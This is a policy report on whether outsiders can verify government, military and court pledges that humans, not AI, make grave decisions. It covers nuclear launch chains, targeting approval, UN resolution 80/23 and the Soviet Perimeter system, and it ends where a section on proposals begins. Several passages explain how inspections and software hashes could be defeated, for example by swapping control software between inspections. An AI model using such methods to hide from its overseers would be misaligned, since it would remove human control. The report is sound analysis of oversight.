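# Can outsiders check that humans still decide? Pledges on nuclear launch, weapons targeting and court rulings

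## What these pledges promise and what checking them would take

Governments, armed forces and courts now use artificial intelligence to help prepare grave decisions, and many have publicly promised that a human will still make them. In May 2026, in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration pledged to keep a human "in the loop" whenever a president decides to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists this pledge among several similar statements. In March 2026, during the American military campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in a video that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also credited AI tools with turning hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's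 *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). By September 2026, the courts of Quebec had issued joint guidelines that let judges use generative AI for some supporting tasks but not in place of their own reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

In this report, a *pledge* is a public promise, legally binding or not, that a human will make a specified kind of decision. An *outsider* is anyone who has no authority over the decision but wants to know how it was made, such as a rival state, the company that supplied the software, a legislator, a party to a lawsuit or an ordinary citizen. *Delegation* means letting a machine make a decision that the pledge reserves for a human. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a human has approved the action.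 A human *on* the loop watches the system and can stop it, but the system can act without approval.

Two promises that sound alike can forbid different things. Cooper's promise covers every decision to shoot. Directive 3000.09, the standing American policy on autonomous weapons, is looser. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. Officials who updated the directive in 2023 wrote in War on the Rocks that it is a misunderstanding to think it requires a human in the loop when forces fire in battle. A weapon that fired without anyone's approval would therefore break Cooper's promise but might not violate the directive, so an outsider who detected it would still have to determine which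 promise applied.

### Capability, procedure and judgment

People who ask whether "a human decided" may want to confirm any of three facts: that the system cannot act without a human (*capability*), that a human step such as an approval or a signature took place this time (*procedure*), or that the human weighed the matter (*judgment*).

Suppose targeting software, which finds, ranks or proposes targets, shows an officer a building with a confidence score of 92%, and she presses "approve" eight seconds later.

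Suppose an inspector examined the system that morning and found that no missile leaves the rail without an approval command. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, sketches how such an inspection could work without exposing every military secret in the machine. The inspector opens only the part that releases the weapon and traces where its instructions come from. If they come from a part that stays closed to inspection, an AI could be sending them and the system fails. If they come only through open parts and lead back to a human source, it passes. (Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are probably too interconnected for anyone to divide them up this way.)

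A pass shows what the system could do that morning, but not who or what sent the approval that afternoon, or how. A colleague could have used the officer's login, somebody could have installed a script that imitates her keystrokes, or she could have approved forty proposals with one click.

For that, the inspector needs evidence about procedure. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, list what a good record would contain: the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying both the operator and the responsible commander. They write that engineers can make the record hard to forge, but that it is still difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. They also point out that the American rules depend on whether a human "selects" the target,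 but leave unclear whether the operator must move a cursor over it or can just say "Go" when there is only one candidate on the screen.

Suppose a perfect audit trail shows that the right officer, alone, looked at the right screen and pressed the button once. It still doesn't show whether she weighed the decision. Eight seconds is far too short to assess an unfamiliar building, but enough if she had studied the building all week.

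This gap is starker for nuclear launch. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a chain with no people in it that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, who then decides. A human is technically in the loop, but that person knows only what the machine has supplied, and people tend to defer too much to computers (automation bias). Lin also recalls a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape somehow ran on an operational American warning computer. Because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack, somebody had to look outside the sensor data to recognize the alarm as false. A meaningful pledge of human judgment promises somebody who can do that. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses before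 Congress raised the same worry about weapons targeting in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Ending secrecy would not fully solve the problem, because even people inside the room, who know more than outsiders, see the officer's judgment only indirectly. Her commander can look up how long she took, which images she opened, how often she turns proposals down and what reasons she noted. But a low rejection rate may mean that she defers to the software, or that the software is good. The commander could also add false proposals to her queue and count how many she catches, a test that no outsider can run. This would reveal something about her habits, but not whether she judged this building carefully. Her own account is the most direct evidence available, but she also has the most reason to remember having been careful.

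A weapon may also be able to act alone while a human approves every attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that its operator makes the final call on each target. Proof that the Altius can attack unaided would therefore not show that anyone broke a pledge.

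Pledges differ in which of these facts they promise, and the difference follows the field to some extent. "In the loop" describes a procedure, and the court pledges mostly go further. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), in Australia, tells its judges that using AI is no substitute for reading or listening to the evidence and submissions, which is a promise about what goes on in a judge's head. India's Gujarat High Court draws its line partly by task. Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* (2026) reports that the court bans the use of AI for drafting judgments as well as for legal reasoning. A computer log could in principle show who or what produced a draft, but it couldn't show who or what did the reasoning.

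### Observability and verification

*Verification* means agreed procedures, such as inspections or exchanges of data, for confirming that a party keeps its pledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. Verification need not be perfect. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit.

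*Observability* is a broader term for how likely outsiders are to notice a breach by any route, and how soon. They might learn of it from a leak, a spy, a lucky journalist or an opposing lawyer who looks up a quotation and can't find it. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged, in answer to a senator's inquiry, that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained factual errors, as Murph (2026) recounts in *Guardrails First*. The AI use came to light without any inspection regime for judges' chambers.

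The border between the two is a little blurred. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work among their layers of verification. A whistleblower channel counts as verification if the parties have agreed to set it up and protect it, unlike an employee's call to a newspaper, even when both reveal the same information. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, which is discouraging for decisions that only a handful of people witness.

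Observability also depends on how often the decision comes up. The *detection probability* of a breach is the chance that someone discovers it within a stated time. If each improperly delegated ruling had a detection probability of 0.05 over a year, and the cases were independent, then a court system that issued twenty of them would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one being discovered. (The figures are only illustrative, and assuming independence tends to overstate the chance, because whatever hides one case often hides the rest.) Habitual delegation is therefore more likely to be discovered than a single act of delegation, and decisions to launch nuclear weapons are extremely rare.

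### Why a missile is easier to check than a decision

Most experience with verification comes from limits on objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that experts built for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American-Soviet ban on a class of land-based missiles. It told one type of missile from another by its neutrons. An inspector who doubted a reading could repeat it, because the missile was still there. Satellites could also detect a state digging silos, building submarines and testing missiles.

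A decision is over in a moment and cannot be measured afterwards. The equipment remains, but it may look the same whether a human or a machine decided. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) shows how much verification depends on a rule's wording. Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays and weapon mounts. Those features don't help if the rule permits armed drones and forbids only attacks without a human command, because the same drone can attack with or without one, depending on its control software. Reading the software would reveal little, even if an army allowed it, because the owner could install another version after the inspectors left and restore the approved one before they came back.

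Lin concludes from similar facts that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable," because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that is actually running on it, and a determined adversary can disguise what that code is for. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful. After an inspection, the inspector could keep a cryptographic hash of the software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. A device on the machine could periodically recompute the hash and transmit it. This would reveal a changed setting, but not if someone changed it and changed it back between two readings, because the hashes would still match.

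Mittelsteadt and Lin disagree less than they seem to. Mittelsteadt assumes that a cheat with enough will and money can get round these methods, and defends them as imperfect but useful, while Lin asks for high confidence. A hash is also evidence only about capability, however often the device sends it, and can't show whether the officer was paying attention.

Large-scale uses of AI resemble missile silos in that outsiders can look for the buildings and electricity required. Baker and colleagues concentrate on these uses, which occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. Ranking a list of targets or drafting a judgment takes far fewer chips and much less time.

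Vague wording makes these pledges even harder to check. A treaty can define missiles by their range. As of July 2026, however, according to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions of how they might use AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not holding active talks on how to implement or enforce the principle of human control.

### Four questions for any case

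How far an outsider can get varies enormously from one setting to another, and four questions bring out the differences.

1. **Who can look?** A commander, a software supplier, a foreign intelligence service and a newspaper reader have very different access to the same event. That one of them could discover a breach is little comfort to the others unless the news travels.
2. **What can they see?** It may bear on capability, procedure or judgment, or it may be only a by-product of the decision, such as a crater or a written ruling.
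3. **When can they see it: before, during or after the decision?** Altmann thinks it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own, but feasible to check months later whether a human ordered a given attack. Late knowledge is worth more in some fields than in others. A higher court can overturn a bad judgment a year on.
4. **What innocent explanation does the same evidence allow?** A ruling that cites a case nobody can find might come from a judge who let a chatbot decide. It might equally come from a judge who thought hard about the dispute, reached a view, and then trusted a clerk's careless footnotes.

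## What nuclear-armed states have promised, and what they declined to publish

Most pledges on nuclear weapons are a single sentence long, so small differences in wording determine how much a government has promised. The Arms Control Association has collected statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of these as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The other two, India and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. The collection has no statement from Israel or North Korea.

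### The pledges in order

In January 2021 an American national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, the British government promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

Two months later the United States, the United Kingdom and France went further. In a joint working paper for that year's conference to review the treaty, they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated most of this in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, but referred to a human "in the loop" instead of "human control and involvement", and covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons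 as well as decisions to start. In 2024 an international summit on military AI in South Korea adopted the joint paper's wording almost unchanged, and Pakistan endorsed the text along with the three Western powers.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress then put a version into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. This is the only pledge on the list that a legislature has enacted, but a court could probably enforce little of it, because it only states a policy about what "should not" happen.

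China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, calls it essential that humans bear the "ultimate responsibility" and that every relevant weapons system be "under human control". These systems presumably include nuclear weapons, but the sentence doesn't mention them. India's foreign secretary was more explicit in February 2026, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control".

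The most recent texts are national reports to the treaty's 2026 review conference. Russia reported that it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation), with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The United States reported in May that it keeps a human "in the loop" "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" on beginning or ending nuclear use. France referred back to the 2022 joint paper.

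### How much each pledge covers

The differences matter most for what happens before and after the leader decides. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state considers, orders and carries out the use of nuclear weapons. The table gives the most natural reading of each pledge in two hypothetical cases. In the first, a state automates everything between its sensors and its leader, as in the chain Lin imagined, and the leader decides based on the machine's recommendation. In the second, the leader decides based on the advice of human staff, and machines alone pass on the order and fire the missiles.

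| Pledge | No human between the sensors and the leader | No human between the leader and the missile |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | Breach | Breach |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Probably allowed | Breach |
| China, November 2025 | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | Breach | Breach |

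China's entry is unclear because a missile that fires only on the leader's command is arguably "under human control", even if nobody else is involved in the launch. The Russian sentence covers the widest subject, "the field of nuclear weapons", but one person might play a "decisive role" in it just by making the final decision.

An outsider checking the Biden and Xi statement would need to learn how one person, or a very small group, reached one decision. Checking the 2022 paper would also require finding out which programs filtered the satellite data, who could overrule them, who drew up the options, and who relayed and carried out the order. No state has published a list of the actions it considers "critical", so even an inspector with full access would have to argue about which actions count.

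The wider pledge, which the three Western powers made, is harder to confirm in full, but a breach may be easier for outsiders to discover by chance. A government that replaced the analysts in a warning centre with software would have to buy the software and reassign the analysts, so contractors and budget officials would know. A leader who simply followed a machine's advice would leave much less evidence.

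The American wording changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 Posture Review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, which suggests a human at each critical step. The 2026 report drops those words, so a lawyer could read it as requiring only one person somewhere in the process each time. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the drafters probably intended nothing more. Still, an outsider who discovered one fully automated step in the warning system could more confidently call it a breach of the 2022 text than of the 2026 text.

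None of these statements gives anyone outside the government a way to check. The closest is the "strict oversight" in the Russian report, but Russia's own leaders carry it out. Russia has also resisted terms that outside checks would need. Commenting on a December 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That objection is fair for "meaningful human control", but an inspector would ask for a record that traces a decision to a person.

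### The understanding between Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the administration prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him, and his account varies from sentence to sentence. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

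These promises differ in scope. A single drone strike is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so the first version covers it and the last does not. All three are weaker in one respect than the 2024 statement, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Taken literally, Bessent's first phrase describes a machine making the decision while a human takes part, which would count as delegation. Outsiders have little to go on besides this television interview, though it would be unfair to read it as if it were a treaty. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes a more general line from China's account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

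Bessent added that competition between the two countries over AI would not affect the agreement. In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, he did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. He also described no way to check compliance.

Other governments could quote the Biden and Xi sentence word for word, and within about a year the UN General Assembly did so in a resolution. They can't quote the agreement that has no published text, because the only detailed account of it is one official's recollection. If either side later automated something the other thought off limits, they would first have to settle what they had agreed.

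### What resolution 80/23 asked for

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which Mexico had drafted. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command and control. The preamble takes note of the Biden and Xi statement and of the French and British pledge, and the numbered paragraphs after it contain the resolution's requests.

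In paragraph 1 the Assembly demands human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", whether or not they contain AI. Earlier pledges had mostly covered decisions rather than whole systems, though France and Britain had promised nearly as much as this in 2022. The demand goes considerably further than China's statement with Biden, which covered only the decision to use the weapons.

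In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges any nuclear-weapon state without a published policy and doctrine on the matter to issue them, and to commit that these systems will remain under human control and will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The policies should both affirm this and "operationalize" it, which presumably means explaining how. The Assembly also asks these states to inform "relevant forums" about their measures and "implementation mechanisms", but doing so is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security".

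Paragraph 3 of the resolution stresses an urgent need for common understandings and "confidence-building measures" to ensure that human control continues. Such measures can be as modest as an exchange of briefings. None of this amounts to verification, a word the resolution uses once, in a passage about how AI might help with nuclear disarmament.

The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico emphasized how little it would require. Its delegate introduced the draft in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and promised that it would create no new mechanism or process and have no cost to the budget, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). A government could have met the request for information with two pages, stating, for example, that two officers always examine the raw sensor data before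 a warning reaches the president.

Outsiders could not have confirmed such a statement, but it would still have been useful, because a specific claim about two officers is much easier to contradict with a leaked manual or a retired officer's memoir than a general claim about human control. The United States, Britain and France had already published their policies, so the main new request to them in paragraph 2 was for this kind of detail.

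### Why the nuclear-armed states did not support it

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The three remaining nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained, according to an analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

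One explanation is that these governments accept human control in principle but resist telling anyone how they ensure it. The governments themselves say that the text was unbalanced, or that the General Assembly was the wrong place for it.

The evidence that they accept the principle is good. France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States after the committee vote. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives the reason for opposing the resolution, then immediately repeats the whole 2022 formula on "informing and executing". The United States renewed its pledge in writing five months after the Assembly's vote. India abstained, but the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records it telling the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons.

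It is harder to tell whether they resist disclosure. France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave one reason for voting no, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and did not mention publication. Several other governments made the same complaint but did not vote no. Australia wanted more on the opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted yes. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities, and India abstained partly because AI might improve nuclear command and control. Since Australia and Switzerland voted yes despite the same complaint, it can't by itself explain why the three Western powers voted no.

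The record of separate votes gives some support to the official explanation. States can ask for separate votes on paragraphs they dislike. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as having asked for votes on this resolution or parts of it. The Assembly voted separately on two passages and kept both. The first, which describes AI's technical flaws and warns that they could lead to accidental nuclear use, passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The second, which put the subject on the next year's agenda, passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. One would expect a government to single out these passages if it thought the text too gloomy about AI, or the Assembly the wrong forum. No state forced a separate vote on paragraph 2, but this is only weak evidence, since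 a government that wanted to avoid publishing anything would be unlikely to want a recorded vote on that point.

The same day, the Assembly voted on a broader resolution about military AI, which refers to "opportunities and challenges". It passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. This fits their stated reason, because the broader resolution had the balance they said the other one lacked. It fits the secrecy explanation equally well, because the broader resolution was not specifically about their nuclear systems.

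The United States opposed the broader resolution too, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes its objection to "creating a global governance regime" for AI. Neither a lack of balance nor nuclear secrecy can therefore fully explain American opposition. The Trump administration seems not to have wanted the United Nations to regulate AI at all.

Russia's delegate gave a fuller explanation than the Western powers did. He called the initiative premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, and said any declaration made without them would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. Russia's own report to the 2026 review conference, which refers to a "decisive role" for humans, appears to be such a declaration. The delegate also wanted the discussion held mainly among states with nuclear weapons, because it touched on extremely sensitive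 matters. Of the official statements, this appeal to sensitivity comes closest to an objection to disclosure. It would carry more weight if those states had been holding such a discussion, but the major ones still were not in July 2026.

Pakistan apparently raised disclosure openly. According to RSIS, it argued that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and what they tell the public about them. It also thought the text was too narrow, since AI creates nuclear risks outside command and control. RSIS describes China's reasoning as close to that of the Western powers. But China had spoken against transparency in the same committee, on a separate nuclear disarmament resolution. It said transparency measures should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, and that others should accept the differences. Paragraph 2 of Mexico's text was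 voluntary, which may help explain why China abstained instead of voting no.

The opponents do not share an objection to being checked either. At the same session, Brazil and Norway proposed a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. France voted for it, but Russia and the United States voted against it. Russia saw no point in designing tools before there was a treaty to verify, and the United States objected to the cost.

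Secrecy therefore explains some of these votes better than others. It fits Pakistan and probably China, and it is part of Russia's case. There is little evidence that it motivated France and Britain. Their stated reason is too weak to justify a no vote, but that does not make secrecy the real one. RSIS suggests another motive, that the nuclear powers wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This would explain why they opposed putting the subject on the next agenda, and why governments that had freely published a pledge refused to let the Assembly demand it of them. A government can reword its own pledge whenever it likes, as Washington did between 2022 and 2026, which it cannot do with a resolution.

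The subject was due to return to the Assembly in autumn 2026, and a second vote would be a fair test of France and Britain's objection. If Mexico added a paragraph on AI's benefits and kept the request for publication, the two countries would have to support the text or find another reason to oppose it. It is unclear whether such a vote has taken place. In early December 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference at the United Nations with their own call for human control of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

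## Nuclear launch: what rivals and the public can see

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so outsiders have no modern launch decision to examine. They have to judge from command systems, exercises and false alarms. They know most about the American system. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that the United States has historically published a great deal about nuclear command, while China and India have released little. Anything outsiders can't see in the American system is probably even harder to see elsewhere.

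### From the first sensor to the last key

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American nuclear command consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) follows these systems through an imagined Russian first strike.

**Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and radars track the missiles. Officers want a warning confirmed by two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and by the 1970s American satellites recognized missile plumes automatically. AI could go further by combining all the sensor data into one assessment and discarding false alarms from space debris or reflected sunlight. But if one program interprets both the infrared and the radar data, a single flaw could produce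 matching false warnings, and the two-source rule would protect less than it seems to.

Officers discuss a warning of attack in a series of scripted conferences. In the first kind they weigh the data, in the second they coordinate a response, and in the third they oversee the sending of orders. The false alarm caused by a training tape in November 1979 led only to a conference of the first kind. Software could replace the officer who doubts a warning, or could sway that officer by attaching a high confidence score to it.

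**Advice.** The president joins the conference and hears the assessment and the options. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines perhaps half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Most of the options come from prepared plans, which US Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, can adapt. If a program drew up the list, it would determine which options reach the president.

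Only the US president can order a nuclear launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president confirms their identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". A government would have to deliberately rebuild this system to give the president's role to a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin knows of no serious proposal to do so.

**Authentication and launch.** The Pentagon turns the order into a short encrypted message, and crews check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and no one knows enough to finish alone. Most weapons also have electronic locks, whose designers slowed the process to leave room for human oversight. AI might help crews spot a forged order, but software that sped up these steps would remove the pauses in which somebody could object.

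The table gives a rough judgment of what three kinds of outsider could learn. The legislator or auditor has a security clearance and asks the right questions.

| Stage | Rival state | Cleared legislator or auditor | Newspaper reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Location of radars and satellites, but not what the software does | Contracts, budgets, test results | Names, costs and general purpose of the systems |
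| Assessment | Almost nothing without a spy | Written procedures, exercise results | Old false alarms, from declassified papers |
| Advice | Very little | How planners prepare options | General statements by commanders, memoirs |
| Order | Nothing until forces move | Rules on authority and codes | An outline of the procedure |
| Authentication | Radio traffic it can record but not read | Design and tests of the safeguards | An outline, with less detail than in 2015 |
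| Launch | Missiles in flight, within minutes | Inspection records for crews and weapons | The launch itself, and descriptions of crew drills |

### What auditors learn and what they can publish

Congress has more power to examine the nuclear command system than any other outsider. It funds the system, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, and can withhold money until it gets answers. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, it restricted some Air Force funds until the service reported on its plans for an airborne command post. The law also requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand cyberattack. In fiscal 2022, Congress ordered an independent "fail-safe" review of risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. The system also has an oversight council, but its members are senior defence officials,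 so it is closer to management than to an outside check.

Most of this oversight concerns cost, schedules and protection against attack. Staff with security clearances could use the same access to ask who checks the software's output in a warning centre. But the Congressional Research Service lists only policy statements on the human role.

Little of what auditors find reaches the public. The web page for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) has the title, date, report number and a notice that no redacted version is available. GAO, Congress's audit office, published a version of a classified 2025 report on replacing land-based missiles but left out some information on plans and capabilities. The rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified. Hays notes that older editions of the Pentagon's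 nuclear handbook gave more detail on launch messages than later ones.

Congress itself may soon hear less often. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026), a House bill would turn a two-yearly report on nuclear forces and command systems into a four-yearly one from 2027. (The same bill would require reports on informal reviews of nuclear policy, which is a step the other way.)

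Citizens therefore depend on people who might know the answer but may not disclose it. Citizens can't infer anything from their silence, because an inspector could publish nothing whether the warning centre was fully automated or everything was in order.

### Perimeter

In the 1970s Soviet planners worried that a sudden strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. They built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article for the New York Times, gave the first public account of how it worked:

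1. In a crisis the general staff sent a special radio station a message that contained part of the codes for unlocking missiles. This activated the station.
2. Instruments at the station checked for a break in contact with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they registered both, the equipment composed a launch order and transmitted it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
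4. Communications rockets there launched themselves. In about 30 minutes of flight they broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the Soviet Union, which fired without any action by their local crews.

Humans clearly acted at the first step, but accounts differ on what they did between the second and the third. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was automatic. In the version associated with the system's designers, duty officers in a deep bunker had to approve the launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that three officers were stationed there when Perimeter entered service in 1985. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, drew on declassified interviews with former Soviet officials and reported that the system may have been fully automatic. Some people doubted that the Soviet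 Union ever fully deployed it.

Blair and the designers could be describing the same bunker. An inspector watching three officers work through a checklist could not have seen whether they were free to refuse. The inspector would have needed to read their standing orders, and probably to know the officers quite well.

American intelligence had watched the system work. On 13 November 1984 it tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an unremarkable test. The first was a communications rocket, which sent the firing order to the second, in Kazakhstan. The Americans saw both flights, but a flight path does not show who or what gave the order to launch.

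They needed insiders for that. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's designers, cautiously shared details with Blair in the early 1990s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Blair also interviewed other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key points. His article appeared almost nine years after the test and nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

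Yarynich thought the secrecy around Perimeter was "utter stupidity", because a system for retaliation deters only an adversary who knows about it. But in a magazine interview quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, he and another designer, Zheleznyakov, also said that guaranteed retaliation would keep overeager Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. Perimeter could serve that purpose even if the United States didn't know about it. By this reasoning, a government might automate part of a launch out of caution and still keep it secret.

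Perimeter is a discouraging case for anyone who relies on leaks. It had antennas, rockets and test flights, and a rival with excellent sensors observed a test, but outsiders didn't learn what the test meant until after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which could have punished insiders for talking. The case may even overstate outsiders' chances of learning about such systems, since nobody can count the ones whose insiders never talked.

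The United States relied on people to guard against the same danger. Blair reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had advance authority to decide, in the president's place, whether to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### The stages before the order

AI is more likely to enter near the beginning of the launch chain than at the end, where Perimeter was meant to take over after the leaders were dead. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders have little wish to give up the order itself. Warning staff, however, have far more data than they can read in a few minutes. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) compares American, Chinese and Russian discussions and finds interest in all three countries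 in using AI for early warning and to support command decisions.

It is unclear how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, helping it interpret "vast data streams". The quoted statement does not specify the data. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), SIPRI's 2026 yearbook says AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. Both could be true, because the command's mission includes much besides launch. But Lin wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any particular country used AI for any particular task in nuclear command, so the yearbook's estimate is probably an informed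 guess.

These early stages are also the hardest for outsiders to observe. An assessment may be one sentence spoken on a secure line, whereas an order involves a named person, a code, a radio message, crews and eventually missiles. If a government kept all its analysts but they came to agree with the software more and more often, nobody outside would notice, and the analysts might not either.

Information from AI can also reach the president from outside the nuclear system. Hays points out that new networks of military and commercial satellites may contribute to nuclear warning without nuclear certification, the formal process for ensuring that a system performs exactly as intended. The Pentagon is also linking its conventional sensors and weapons through AI tools that nuclear forces could use. An auditor who examined every certified nuclear system could therefore miss the program that produced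 the first warning.

A statement that the president gave the order can be true without showing how much software shaped the decision. Suppose software merges the sensor data, rates an attack 97% certain and ranks three responses, and the president picks the first within six minutes. If forty analysts did the same work and the president made the same choice, the launch code, the message and the crews' actions would be identical. The speed would not reveal the software either, because designers built the American system for quick decisions by humans.

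### Proposals to make human control visible

In 2025 and 2026, several organizations proposed ways to strengthen the promise of human control. Some of these proposals would make a launch safer but show outsiders little.

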